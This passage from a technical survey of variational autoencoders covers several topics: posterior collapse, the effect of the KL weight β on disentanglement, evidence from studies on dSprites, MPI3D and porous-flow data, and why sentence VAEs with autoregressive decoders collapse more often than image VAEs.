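2. A VAE with the same networks usually reconstructs no better, because its encoder also adds noise.
3. The learned noise variance settles at the average squared error, so it stays high.
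4. A high noise variance weakens the reconstruction term relative to the KL term, and above some finite value the collapsed solution scores better.

If this is right, gradually raising the weight of the KL term during training will not reliably prevent collapse, because the autoencoder causes it. But both results are about latent variables that carry no information, and a VAE can avoid collapse completely and still mix position with size in its latent variables.

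A VAE's objective does not have unusually many local minima either. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders, which represent each input with only a few active latent variables, with a VAE-based alternative. In a simplified setting, the sparse autoencoder's loss can have exponentially more local minima than the VAE-based loss. The VAE-based loss averages over noise in the latent variables, which can smooth away some minima.

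### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images with a few factors of variation occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021) studied whether VAEs with learned noise find this surface in *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*. On such data, as the noise shrinks towards zero, the model assigns ever higher density to the surface and the ELBO rises without limit.

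In the linear case, it does so both for the correct decoder and for decoders that generate data in too many dimensions. For a slightly simplified loss, Koehler and colleagues proved that gradient descent in very small steps nevertheless shrinks the surplus dimensions exponentially fast. Their trained linear VAEs always found the right number of dimensions, but not the right variances within them. In one example, the largest true variance was 16.4 and the learned one was 7.85.

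Nonlinear VAEs often failed to find the right surface. In one dataset, several coordinates were independent Gaussians and another was an S-shaped function of their weighted sum. A VAE trained on seven-dimensional data of this kind reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but when it generated new data, the dependent coordinate looked like a Gaussian that varied independently of the others, as if it were an extra factor.

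Koehler and colleagues prove that this wrong solution also drives the ELBO towards infinity, but their formula implies that the correct solution has a higher ELBO once the noise is low enough. The ELBO grows like (d − a) ln(1/ε), where d is the dimension of the data, a is the number of active latent variables and ε is the standard deviation of the noise. At ε = 0.01, each unnecessary latent variable therefore lowers the ELBO by about 4.6 nats, apart from a constant. So when the noise is low enough, missing the correct solution is at least partly a failure of optimisation.

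Their other dataset consisted of points on a sphere. When they stopped the noise from falling below a set level, the VAE consistently used one more latent variable than the sphere has dimensions. Topology explains this better than optimisation does, because a continuous encoder needs the extra variable to give every point on a sphere its own code, just as it needs two variables for a one-dimensional circle. Without the limit on the noise, some models used even more latent variables, such as five for an ordinary two-dimensional sphere.

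### The porous-flow study

Few studies have examined optimisation and disentanglement in the same model. *Disentangling Generative Factors of Physical Fields Using Variational Autoencoders* (Jacobsen and Duraisamy, 2021) did so with simulations of fluid flowing through porous material. Each sample recorded pressure and velocity on a 65-by-65 grid. Two factors controlled how easily fluid could pass through each part of the material. The VAE had two latent variables and β = 1.

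Jacobsen and Duraisamy took a trained VAE that disentangled the factors almost perfectly and measured the loss along straight lines from its weights to the starting weights of ten untrained networks. Between the two, they found a region of minima where the latent variables had collapsed. They found no such minima along 1,000 lines leading from the trained weights in random directions, so the region lies only in the direction of the weights where training normally begins. They usually avoided it by starting training with β at about 10⁻⁷ and raising it later.

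A minimum along a line is not necessarily a minimum in all directions, and this network has about 800,000 weights. But training runs did get stuck in collapsed solutions, which suggests the obstacle is real.

Avoiding collapse did not guarantee disentanglement. Two VAEs that differed only in their starting weights reached losses of −9.50 and −9.42, where lower is better. The one with the lower loss was almost perfectly disentangled, and the other was not. This is what we would expect if optimisation caused the failure, but one pair of runs with such similar losses is weak evidence.

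Stronger evidence came from an experiment with labels. Jacobsen and Duraisamy added a term that rewarded the encoder for matching the true factors on a few labelled samples. With about 1 per cent of the samples labelled, training began to disentangle the factors consistently, and with 3 to 8 per cent, different runs learned nearly identical latent variables. The training losses did not noticeably change. Disentangled solutions therefore had about the same loss as entangled ones, so the objective favoured one kind over the other only weakly, if at all.

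Jacobsen and Duraisamy attribute this insensitivity partly to the Gaussian prior. But in their test, they rotated the encoder's covariances along with its means, so the test left out the effect of requiring the posterior's covariance to be diagonal.

They also replaced the fixed prior with a learned one and used factors whose values formed four clusters at the corners of a square. About half of 50 runs disentangled the factors reasonably well. In the others, the codes were rotated by about 45 degrees. The KL term had a local minimum near that angle, so training may have got stuck at a specific entangled solution in these runs.

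### What variation between seeds shows

The large differences between seeds that Locatello and colleagues measured show that training can end at different solutions. They are not direct evidence of failed optimisation, because they don't show that the disentangled solutions have higher ELBOs. An objective that scored entangled and disentangled solutions equally would produce the same variation.

The weak relationship between the ELBO and disentanglement does not settle the question either. Misaligned axes lowered the ELBO by only 0.22 nats in the linear example, while final ELBOs in the MNIST experiment by Lucas and colleagues varied by about 2.7 nats between runs, even with the best starting noise. Differences in reconstruction quality would hide such a small penalty.

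Agreement between seeds is equally hard to interpret. If every run gives the same entangled result, that result may score best on the objective, or the same obstacle may keep every run from reaching a better-scoring one.

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, made practical use of agreement. Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), is the rule that Estermann and colleagues later tested on dSprites. It works as follows:

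1. Train several models with each combination of settings, using different seeds.
2. Pair each model with others that have the same settings.
3. For each pair, measure how well each latent variable in one model matches each latent variable in the other. Ignore order, sign and collapsed variables, and give a high score only if the variables match one to one.
4. Take the median of each model's scores.

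Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 models, covering six VAE methods and three datasets. On dSprites and Shapes3D, UDR's rankings had an average correlation of 0.54 with those from four scores that use the true factors. The correlation rose to 0.60 when they compared models across all settings. The four scores had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another, which is not much higher than UDR's correlation with them. UDR's rankings were useful even with only five comparisons per model.

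UDR sometimes seemed more reliable than a score based on labels. One β-TCVAE had a slightly higher FactorVAE score than one β-VAE (0.774 against 0.751) but a clearly lower UDR (0.444 against 0.607). The latent traversals supported the UDR ranking.

UDR cannot identify a single good model among bad ones, because no other model resembles it. It also does not penalise models for missing factors, which is why it favoured incomplete models in the tests by Estermann and colleagues. Three years after UDR, *Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (2022) still described model selection without labels as an open problem.

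UDR's success suggests that many runs on simple images find the same disentangled solution while the rest reach different ones, as expected if the objective had one good optimum and many poor ones. But if the objective favours an entangled solution, as it can when factors are correlated, better training would lead runs to converge on that solution, and UDR would select it.

### Starting from the right answer

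A more direct test would be to train a VAE with labels until each latent variable follows one factor, then remove the labels and continue training with the ordinary objective. Researchers would then compare its final ELBO with those of VAEs trained from random weights with the same settings.

| After the labels are removed, the VAE | Final ELBO compared with the entangled runs | Most likely explanation |
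|---|---|---|
| Stays disentangled | Higher | Ordinary training misses a better solution |
| Stays disentangled | About equal | The objective is nearly indifferent |
| Stays disentangled | Lower | The objective prefers entanglement, but training is stuck at the disentangled solution |
| Becomes entangled as its ELBO rises | Equal or higher | The objective prefers entanglement |

The test needs many runs because the differences may be small. The encoder should also have time to adapt to the ordinary objective before the first measurement. Otherwise, a poor match between encoder and decoder could make the disentangled solution look worse than it is.

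Researchers have run parts of this test on artificial data, with different results. Yacoby and colleagues started half of their runs on the figure-of-eight data from the true parameters, but the VAE still learned the wrong distribution, so the objective caused the failure. In Kumar and Poole's two-dimensional experiments, the runs with higher ELBOs converged on a single orientation, so better optimisation would have helped. In Jacobsen and Duraisamy's porous-flow study, labels changed the latent variables without noticeably changing the loss, which is consistent with an objective that has nearly the same value for different latent variables. However, the researchers kept the labels throughout training, so they did not test whether the VAE would have stayed disentangled without them.

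None of these studies ran the full test on images. MPI3D would suit it well, because its renderings and photographs share the same known factors, so comparing the results on the two would show whether realism changes the cause of failure. The test is much harder to run on CelebA, because nobody has the complete list of factors needed to build the disentangled starting point.

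## What does the KL weight β change?

β is part of the objective that the researcher chooses, and better optimisation finds a better solution to that objective. Raising β gives the KL term more weight, so the latent variables carry less information about each image. Researchers have explained why this often helps disentanglement by describing a higher β as a tighter limit on information, a stronger penalty on dependence between latent variables, or a larger assumed amount of noise in the images. All three explanations can be correct because they describe the same change to the objective, but researchers dispute which effect of that change separates the factors.

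### A limit on information

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* treats each latent variable as a noisy channel. The average KL term is an upper limit on the information that gets through. A high β limits the VAE to a few nats, and it does best to use them for whatever improves the reconstruction most.

The paper measured this order of priority on dSprites. A decoder received the true factor values with a learned amount of noise added to each, and training kept the total KL close to a target that rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, only the two position factors carried information, and scale began to carry some at about 6 nats. Reconstructions showed the correct shape at 15.4 nats and the correct rotation at 23.8. Because the model was given the true factors, the experiment shows which ones it encodes when the KL is limited, but not whether a VAE would give each one its own latent variable.

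The paper attributes the separate latent variables to the diagonal posterior, which can encode factors with different precision only if they have different latent variables. In a small test on images of a blurred spot, a VAE with β = 1 spread the spot's two coordinates over four latent variables, and the spot sometimes jumped during a traversal. With β = 150, the VAE used two latent variables and the spot moved smoothly.

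### A penalty on dependence

Chen and colleagues split the KL term, averaged over the dataset, into three parts:

average KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) = I(x; z) + KL( q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ) ) + Σⱼ KL( q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ) )

Averaged over the data, the KL term is the sum of three parts. The first is I(x; z), the mutual information between an image and its code. The second is the total correlation, which measures the dependence among the latent variables. The third measures how far each latent variable's overall distribution departs from the prior. β multiplies all three, so a β-VAE cannot penalise dependence without also penalising the information the code carries about the image.

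For example, suppose a VAE has two latent variables, and the encoder's distribution for every image has a variance of 0.2 for each variable. Across images, the means are Gaussian with a variance of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.75. Each latent variable then has an overall variance of 1, so the last part of the KL term is zero. The average KL term is 1.61 nats, made up of 1.39 nats of information and 0.22 nats of total correlation. Raising β from 1 to 4 adds 4.83 nats to the penalty, 4.16 of which come from the information part.

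Chen and colleagues designed β-TCVAE to avoid this by applying β only to the total correlation. The total correlation depends on the codes of the whole dataset, so they estimate it from each small batch of images. On dSprites and a set of synthetic faces, β-TCVAE reached higher MIGs than β-VAE when β was high. They attribute the difference to β-VAE's penalty on information. Removing the information penalty from β-TCVAE made no significant difference.

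These results suggest that the total correlation is the most useful of the three parts to penalise. But penalising it isn't enough to guarantee disentanglement, since normalizing flows are also trained to make their codes independent and still mix the factors.

### A larger assumed noise

For a Gaussian decoder with output d(z), N pixels and a fixed noise variance σ², the reconstruction term is the average of

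log p(x|z) = −‖x − d(z)‖² / 2σ² − (N/2) ln(2πσ²)

The last part is a constant. Dividing the whole β-VAE objective by β gives

−E[ ‖x − d(z)‖² ] / 2βσ² − KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the ELBO of a standard VAE with a noise variance of βσ². Dividing by β doesn't change which networks are optimal, so a β-VAE with β = 4 and σ² = 0.5 has the same optimal solutions as a standard VAE with σ² = 2. Allen credits this equivalence to Lucas and colleagues and extends it to other decoders, where raising β flattens the distribution to p(x|z)^(1/β). The Gaussian version requires σ² to stay fixed, because the constant depends on σ² and would change if training adjusted it.

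Values of β from different papers may not be comparable. A program that averages the squared error over 4,096 pixels, instead of summing it, in effect multiplies β by 4,096.

When the model assumes more noise, its posteriors widen, because more codes could have produced a given image. Allen suggests that this widening is why a higher β helps disentanglement. A diagonal posterior favours orthogonal columns in the decoder Jacobian, on average over the region it covers. When β is low, these regions are small and may not touch, so the decoder could use different axes in different places. Raising β makes the regions overlap, which would discourage this. The mechanism is plausible but unproven.

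Overlap also explains why a high β blurs images. When a code could have come from several images, the best output is a weighted average of them. Allen reproduces an illustration in which the data are points arranged in small circles. At β = 0.55 the VAE reconstructs the points accurately. As β rises, it first merges neighbouring points and then replaces each circle with its centre. At β = 60 it reconstructs every point as the centre of the whole dataset.

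### Which latent variables survive

In a linear VAE, we can calculate exactly what a given β removes. Suppose the data have variances of 9, 4 and 1 along three principal directions, σ² is fixed at 0.5, and the model has three latent variables.

If a latent variable carries R nats about a direction with variance λ, the remaining squared error along that direction is λe^(−2R). At first, added information improves the reconstruction term at a rate of λ/σ² nats per nat and increases the weighted KL term by β nats per nat, so encoding the direction lowers the loss only if λ > βσ². The benefit shrinks as the error falls, and the best encoder stops when the remaining error equals βσ², which gives R = ½ ln(λ/(βσ²)).

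| β | βσ² | Nats for variance 9 | Nats for variance 4 | Nats for variance 1 | Active latent variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) gives exact conditions for partial and complete collapse in linear latent variable models, and finds that these conditions do not depend on the variance of the prior. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* (2023) finds that when β is above a threshold, collapse is inevitable however long the model trains.

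The variances in this example measure how much the pixels change, regardless of how much a person cares about the change. In a set of portraits, the variance of 9 might come from camera exposure, 4 from the background and 1 from the direction of the person's gaze. Raising β above 2 removes gaze, but removing the background takes a β above 8, so no β discards the background and keeps gaze.

This conflict is mild on dSprites, where the background is plain and the largest factor changes the pixels only about three times as much as the smallest. Photographs contain many more factors, and their effects on the pixels probably differ far more in size. A β low enough to keep the weak factors leaves the strong ones with narrow posteriors. If wide posteriors promote disentanglement, the strong factors lose that benefit.

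In the linear case, raising β doesn't strengthen the preference for the right axes. The penalty for rotating two active latent variables, relative to the KL term, is the same for any noise variance. Raising β can still help by switching off latent variables that encode only noise. *Learning Dynamics in Linear VAE* finds that when β is lower than the strength of the background noise, a spare latent variable fits that noise, and that the model generalises best when β equals the noise strength. Any further benefit must come from the decoder's nonlinearity, as in Allen's explanation.

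### Collapse in nonlinear networks

In *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (2025), Li, Zhang and colleagues extended the threshold for complete collapse to nonlinear networks. They showed that the collapsed solution becomes stable when βσ² exceeds the largest variance of the data along any principal direction. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, that variance was 22.15 after rescaling. With σ² = 1, a convolutional VAE's KL term fell to zero at about that value of β, as predicted. On small greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, they varied σ² instead of β and again found collapse near the predicted value, 23.78. The latent variables seemed to collapse one after another, as in the linear example.

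Stability is a local property, though, so a better solution can exist elsewhere. Suppose the data consist of 100 equally common images, each with a different single pixel switched on. The largest variance is 0.01, so the collapsed solution is stable at βσ² = 0.02. But if we divide the objective by β, a code that identifies the image would improve the reconstruction term by almost 25 nats, and seven latent variables could provide that code with a KL term of less than 10 nats. Collapse at that β would therefore be a failure of optimisation. Data that form clusters may contain structure worth encoding even when no single direction has a large variance.

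### Evidence for a middle value

If a low β leaves factors mixed and a high β removes them, disentanglement should peak at an intermediate value. The clearest test on standard datasets is in Vu, Wan and Wei's *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (2026). They trained convolutional VAEs with 15 latent variables on dSprites, Shapes3D and the real photographs in MPI3D, using eight values of β from 1 to 256 and ten seeds. On all three datasets, the MIG and SAP scores were highest at intermediate values of β and fell at large values, most of all on the photographs.

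At high β, a score can be low because information about the factors is missing, even if the remaining latent variables are not entangled. In the linear example at β = 10, the one active latent variable represents its direction without mixing in the others, but the other two directions add nothing to the MIG. Vu and colleagues prove for linear models that the MIG and SAP both fall to zero as information about the factors disappears. At low β, a low MIG can instead mean that the latent variables mix the factors.

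*A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (Sikka, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) found that an intermediate β was best on a different measure, inference error, which is the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. The researchers could calculate the true posterior exactly because their data were noisy linear mixtures of independent Gaussian factors.

When the model is fully optimized for each β, raising β provably never increases the KL term and never improves the reconstruction term. Among these optimal solutions, the standard ELBO is highest at β = 1. If the decoder is fixed, β = 1 also gives the lowest inference error, because this error is the log-likelihood minus the ELBO, and the log-likelihood is constant. Any advantage of another β for inference must therefore come from its effect on the decoder.

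In their worked model, two factors affected 128 measurements in almost the same way, so the cosine between the decoder columns was about 0.99. As β increased, the inference error fell and then rose. They then mixed ten MNIST digits in random proportions, added noise, and trained nonlinear VAEs from 100 random starting points. The error was again lowest at an intermediate β.

Sikka and colleagues attribute this to the diagonal posterior, which cannot represent how the factors depend on each other once the image is known. This limitation explains why no β makes inference perfect, but it is only indirect evidence about disentanglement because the experiments did not include a disentanglement score.

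### Does every β above 1 cause collapse?

Vu and colleagues also prove that any β above 1 leads to complete collapse in their linear model, however large the variances of the data. This seems to contradict the linear example, in which one latent variable stays active at β = 10.

The difference is in the decoder's noise. The example fixes it at σ² = 0.5 in every direction, while the decoder in the theorem learns a full covariance matrix for its noise. It can therefore set the noise along each direction to match the remaining error, λe^(−2R). The reconstruction term for that direction is then

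−½ ln(λe^(−2R)) + constant = R + constant

When the data are Gaussian, the decoder's noise alone can reproduce their whole distribution, so the decoder doesn't need latent variables. Each nat of information in the code improves the reconstruction term by exactly one nat and adds β nats to the KL penalty. These effects cancel when β = 1. When β is above 1, the penalty is larger than the improvement, so the best code carries no information.

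The published proof shows that repeated updates of the model shrink the encoder's weights by a factor of β at each step, up to a bounded factor. Consistent with this, both these updates and an ordinary optimiser reached the collapsed solution when β was above 1 in simulations with 100 measurements, five true factors and 50 trials per setting.

The theorem depends heavily on this freedom. Many VAEs that learn their noise use one variance for all pixels, which changes the result. Suppose the data have 100 dimensions, with variances of 9, 4 and 1 along three directions and 0.01 along the other 97. At β = 4, the best shared noise variance is about 0.011, and three latent variables stay active. Complete collapse becomes stable only when β exceeds the largest variance divided by the average variance, which is about 60 here. A shared variance cannot be large along one direction and small along the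 others, so the decoder still needs latent variables to describe the strong directions.

The theorem also doesn't cover Vu and colleagues' image experiments. Their convolutional VAEs had a Bernoulli decoder, which outputs a probability for each pixel and has no separate noise covariance to learn. Disentanglement declined gradually in these models, and it peaked at an intermediate β, which would be impossible if every β above 1 caused complete collapse. The experiments support the general claim that a large β erases information, but not the threshold at 1.

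### Adding a second reconstruction penalty

To protect information at high β, Vu and colleagues add a penalty on squared reconstruction error with its own weight, λ (not the data variance above). They trained ordinary β-VAEs for 150,000 steps, then for 50,000 more with λ between 0 and 32. On all three datasets, a positive λ improved reconstruction and kept the MIG and SAP higher at large β.

For a Gaussian decoder with fixed noise, adding the new penalty has the same effect as lowering β to β/(1 + 2λσ²), because the two squared-error terms combine. In the linear example, β = 10 with λ = 8 has the same best solutions as β = 1.1 without the penalty, so all three latent variables become active again.

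With a Bernoulli decoder, the two changes differ because the original reconstruction term is not a squared error, but they may still work in much the same way. Vu and colleagues compared their method with models that kept λ = 0, not with models whose β fell during the last 50,000 steps, so the benefit could come mostly from relaxing the KL penalty late in training. Their rule for choosing β and λ also uses the MIG, which requires knowing the true factors. They acknowledge that preserving information does not solve the identifiability problem.

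### Learning β from the data

*L-VAE* tries to avoid choosing β by hand. It learns one weight for the reconstruction loss and another for the KL term, together with the networks. If A is the reconstruction loss and K is the KL term, its loss is

A/a + K/b + a + b

where a and b are positive numbers that training adjusts. The effective β is a/b. For given values of A and K, the loss is lowest when a = √A and b = √K, so β settles towards √(A/K). This balances the sizes of the two losses, but nothing in the formula refers to disentanglement. It also depends on the units of the data, since doubling all pixel values doubles √A, while keeping the same trade-off would require four times the β.

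*L-VAE* compares this method with VAEs that have a fixed β. Two of the datasets it uses are Falcor3D, which shows a rendered living room under changing light, and Isaac3D, which shows a rendered robot arm in a kitchen. The β-VAE has β = 4 on Falcor3D and β = 2 on the other datasets.

| Dataset | β learned by L-VAE | MIG, β = 1 | MIG, β-VAE | MIG, L-VAE | FactorVAE score, β-VAE | FactorVAE score, L-VAE |
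|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 1.39 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| MPI3D | 1.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Falcor3D | 2.34 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Isaac3D | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

L-VAE usually reconstructed inputs better than the β-VAE, but neither was consistently more disentangled. L-VAE also does not remove the need for labels, because the researchers used a disentanglement score on labelled images to choose the learning rate, batch size and training length for every model in the comparison.

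The paper also reports that a β below 1 can improve disentanglement on MPI3D and Isaac3D, in line with Fil and colleagues' finding that 0.1 worked best on rendered MPI3D images. The table offers little support for this claim on Isaac3D, where the MIG is three times as high at β = 2 as at β = 1. Training differences may also be hiding the effect of β. On Falcor3D, the reconstruction loss was 215 at β = 1 and 105 at β = 4. Sikka and colleagues proved that raising β cannot improve reconstruction at the best solution, so at least one of those models must have been far from its optimum.

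### Changing β during training

A researcher can also raise the limit on information during training. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* replaces the usual KL penalty with a penalty on the distance between the KL term and a target. On dSprites, the target rises from 0 to 25 nats over 100,000 steps. This is meant to let the VAE learn the strongest factor first, then add weaker ones without disturbing it. On a coloured version of dSprites, the traversals showed separate latent variables for position, size, shape, rotation and colour, and the reconstructions were sharp. The paper gives no disentanglement scores for this method. Locatello and colleagues later tested it under the name AnnealedVAE and found that none of the methods they compared was consistently best.

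ControlVAE adjusts β automatically to keep the KL term near a fixed target. In the *L-VAE* experiments, with a target of 18 nats, it had the highest MIG on dSprites (0.34) but a lower MIG than the β-VAE on the other three datasets. The target is a new setting to tune, and a value that works well for dSprites may not suit richer images.

Allen tried lowering β directly during training. A high β early on should establish the axes while posteriors are wide, and a low β later should sharpen the images. In a preliminary trial on dSprites, a constant β of 1 gave good disentanglement but blurry images, and a constant β of 0.001 gave sharp images without clear disentanglement. Lowering β exponentially from 1 to 0.001 gave both sharp images and good disentanglement, as judged from a chart of how much information each latent variable carried about each factor.

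Other schedules raise β from near zero, as Jacobsen and Duraisamy did to avoid collapse early in training. The latent variables can then start carrying information before the KL penalty becomes strong, but the weak early penalty also leaves the posteriors narrow when the axes first form.

In Allen's trial, the model with a falling β and the one with a constant β of 0.001 finished with the same objective but different axes. That objective may have several solutions where training can settle, and the high β early in training may have led the first model to a disentangled one. Alternatively, the axes may have been drifting too slowly for the change to show before training stopped. Training both models for much longer at β = 0.001 would help distinguish these explanations.

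## Why is text harder than images?

Researchers usually raise β above 1 to improve disentanglement on images, but they often have to set it well below 1 for sentences, because otherwise the latent variables carry no information. This difference comes partly from the data and partly from the kind of decoder that sentences need.

### What changes when the data are words

A sentence is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A pixel can get slightly brighter, but a token can only be replaced by a different token. If each word is represented by a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, any two different words are a squared distance of 2 apart, so "cat" is as far from "kitten" as from "although". The same problem occurs in XYSquares, the artificial images that VAEs disentangled poorly, where every move changed the pixels by the same amount.

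Grammar makes distances even less informative. Putting "you will attend the party" into the past gives "you attended the party". Two words become one and the rest move up a place, so a position-by-position comparison finds four differences. Replacing "party" with "wedding" produces only one. In a negative sentence, the same change of tense also produces only one, because "will not attend" becomes "did not attend". The size of the effect of tense therefore depends on whether the sentence is negative, which violates Allen's condition on column lengths.

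The factors underlying text are disputed. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, note that researchers still debate how meaning, syntax and word choice combine when people produce language. Some factors also apply to only some sentences. Every dSprites shape has a size, but English pronouns show gender only in the third person singular, so "we will attend the party" has no value for gender.

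Neural networks can learn a vector for each word, which restores some notion of distance, but not always a useful one. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues introduced the VAE for sentences in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) and found that sentences with similar syntax and topic but opposite sentiment could have similar codes.

### How a strong decoder causes posterior collapse

In a typical image VAE, the decoder predicts each pixel from the latent code alone. Text VAEs usually have an autoregressive decoder, which predicts each word from the code and all the previous words:

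p(x|z) = p(x₁|z) · p(x₂|x₁, z) · p(x₃|x₁, x₂, z) · …

During training, a text decoder receives the true previous words, which often make the code unnecessary. By contrast, suppose an image dataset contains only two equally common images, which differ in 200 black-or-white pixels. Without a code, the decoder must give each of those pixels a probability of one half, so the reconstruction loss is 200 ln 2, or about 139 nats. A code that identifies the image eliminates that loss and adds only 0.69 nats to the KL term.

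Now suppose the dataset contains two equally common sentences that differ in six words. Without a code, an autoregressive decoder can do no better than assign probability 1/2 to each option for the first of these words, which adds 0.69 nats to the reconstruction loss. It can then predict the other five with certainty from the first. A code would reduce the reconstruction loss by only 0.69 nats and would still add 0.69 nats to the KL term, so the total loss would not fall.

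The same calculation shows why the loss depends little on how similar the sentences are. If a code could have come from either sentence, the ambiguity adds 0.69 nats to the loss, whether the sentences differ in one word or six.

With β = 1, a sufficiently flexible autoregressive decoder therefore gains nothing from the code, and any inefficiency in the encoder makes using it worse than ignoring it. Bowman and colleagues' account of training explains how a VAE reaches the collapsed solution:

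1. Early in training, the code is mostly noise, while the previous words are a reliable guide. The decoder learns common word sequences first.
2. The decoder is a recurrent network called an LSTM, which is sensitive to small changes in its internal state. Noise in the code disturbs its predictions, so it learns to ignore the code.
3. Almost no gradient then reaches the encoder through the decoder.
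4. The KL term still penalises every departure from the prior, so the encoder returns the prior for every sentence.
5. The VAE is now an ordinary language model. A small change to either network alone does not improve the objective, so training stays there.

Without special measures, almost all of Bowman and colleagues' training runs ended this way.

### The remedies and what they cost

Bowman and colleagues proposed two remedies, both applied during training. KL annealing gradually raises the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1. Word dropout hides some of the previous words from the decoder, which forces it to rely on the code.

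They tested both on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. The table gives the average loss on test data, with the KL term in brackets.

| Model | Decoder sees previous words | Decoder sees no previous words |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 100 | 135 |
| VAE | 101 (2) | 125 (15) |

With an ordinary decoder, the VAE used its code a little but fitted the data slightly worse than a plain language model. Hiding all the previous words from the decoder made the code much more useful but raised the VAE's loss from 101 to 125. When Bowman and colleagues trained such a decoder on novels, its output was no longer plausible English.

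Even with annealing, the KL term usually falls to zero once its weight reaches 1, unless researchers also use word dropout or stop training early, according to *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022). Another option is to change the decoder. *Generating Sentences Using a Dynamic Canvas* (2018) describes a decoder that avoids collapse without word dropout, though its training still includes annealing.

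Keeping β below 1 also prevents collapse, but *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) warns that too small a KL penalty makes the autoencoder nearly deterministic. It also describes a method whose posterior is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which places the codes on a sphere and spreads them equally in every direction around their mean. The method fixes the amount of spread, so the KL term is constant and training cannot reduce it.

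These last two remedies may make disentanglement harder. A low β narrows the posteriors, and Allen suggests that wide posteriors keep a decoder's axes consistent. A von Mises–Fisher distribution keeps its form under any rotation, so the posterior no longer favours particular latent axes. Preventing collapse in a text VAE can therefore remove the property that best explains disentanglement on images.

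### A test on synthetic sentences

Zhang and colleagues built two sets of artificial sentences with known factors. Each YNOC sentence gives a year and a person's name, occupation and city, in one of three word orders. With 10 years, 40 names, 20 occupations, 30 cities and the three word orders, there are 720,000 possible sentences. The POS set has a varied grammar, and its factors are the words chosen for each part of speech, such as noun or adverb. Some sentences have no adverb or preposition, so not every sentence has every factor.

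The VAEs had LSTM encoders and decoders, with four latent variables for YNOC and eight for POS. A latent variable counts as active if its mean varies noticeably between sentences. The CCI-VAE holds the KL term near a target of 10 nats, and the MAT-VAE encourages sparse codes. The YNOC results are averages over five runs. The table's fourth column is the sum of the second and third.

| Model | KL term | Reconstruction loss | Sum | Active latent variables, of 4 |
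|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, β = 1 | 0.02 | 13.48 | 13.50 | 0.4 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.8 | 1.39 | 12.14 | 13.53 | 1.0 |
| β-VAE, β = 0.2 | 4.25 | 9.72 | 13.97 | 1.0 |
| CCI-VAE | 10.00 | 9.48 | 19.48 | 3.4 |
| MAT-VAE, β = 0.01 | 15.38 | 7.12 | 22.50 | 3.2 |

The sum is the negative of the standard ELBO, so lower is better. For 720,000 equally likely sentences, the lowest possible average is ln 720,000, or 13.49 nats. The collapsed VAE reached 13.50, so its decoder had learned the distribution almost perfectly without a code. Better optimisation could not have fixed the collapse, because a disentangled solution could at best have matched this sum. The collapsed VAE also had the lowest sum on POS.

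The β-VAEs avoided collapse but had only about one active latent variable for four factors, so they could not encode each factor in a separate variable. The CCI-VAE kept more variables active but used them inefficiently. Its KL term was 10 nats, yet its reconstruction loss was only 4 nats lower than the collapsed model's.

Zhang and colleagues computed six disentanglement scores. The models' average scores differed little and the scores varied widely between runs, as Locatello and colleagues had found for images. The MAT-VAE with β = 0.01 was most often among the top three on YNOC, but it did poorly on POS. The scores are doubtful here because the collapsed VAE appeared among the top three on POS three times.

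The traversals were worse than the scores suggested. Each sequence in an even simpler dataset had four symbols, each chosen independently from 20 options. Zhang and colleagues picked two high-scoring VAEs and moved between two codes, changing one latent variable at a time. The first latent variable changed the first symbol in one VAE, and both the first and second symbols in the other. The other three latent variables did nothing in either VAE.

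Text may be harder partly because of how the code enters the decoder. These models used the code only to set the decoder's initial state. Supplying it at every word instead raised the average number of active latent variables from 1.2 to 2.0 on YNOC and from 2.2 to 4.0 on POS, with almost the same KL term. It also generally improved the disentanglement scores.

### Real reviews and holes in the latent space

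In *On Variational Learning of Controllable Representations for Text without Supervision*, Xu, Cheung and Cao (2019) trained a β-VAE with 80 latent variables and β = 0.35 on Yelp restaurant reviews. They gave the encoder extra training to prevent collapse. One latent variable predicted whether a review was positive or negative with about 75 per cent accuracy, while the others did little better than chance. By this test, the VAE had partly separated sentiment without labels.

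Changing that variable did not reliably change only the sentiment. In the table, accuracy is how often a separate classifier detected the intended sentiment. BLEU measures word overlap with the original sentence on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change | Accuracy | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Move the variable by one standard deviation | 26.8% | 27.9 |
| Move it by two standard deviations | 57.5% | 11.7 |
| Set it to its most extreme value | 88.1% | 4.6 |
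| Use Xu and colleagues' own model | 60.2% | 33.7 |

Large changes usually produced the right sentiment but a different review. In one example, a complaint about a pizza became praise for the service.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to holes in the latent space, which are regions with few training codes. The decoder learns only from codes that the encoder produces, so its output elsewhere is unpredictable. They found that the changed codes lay in these holes, and that larger changes moved them to regions with even fewer training codes. They also mapped the densely filled regions, and found one connected region for an image VAE but many separate ones for a text VAE.

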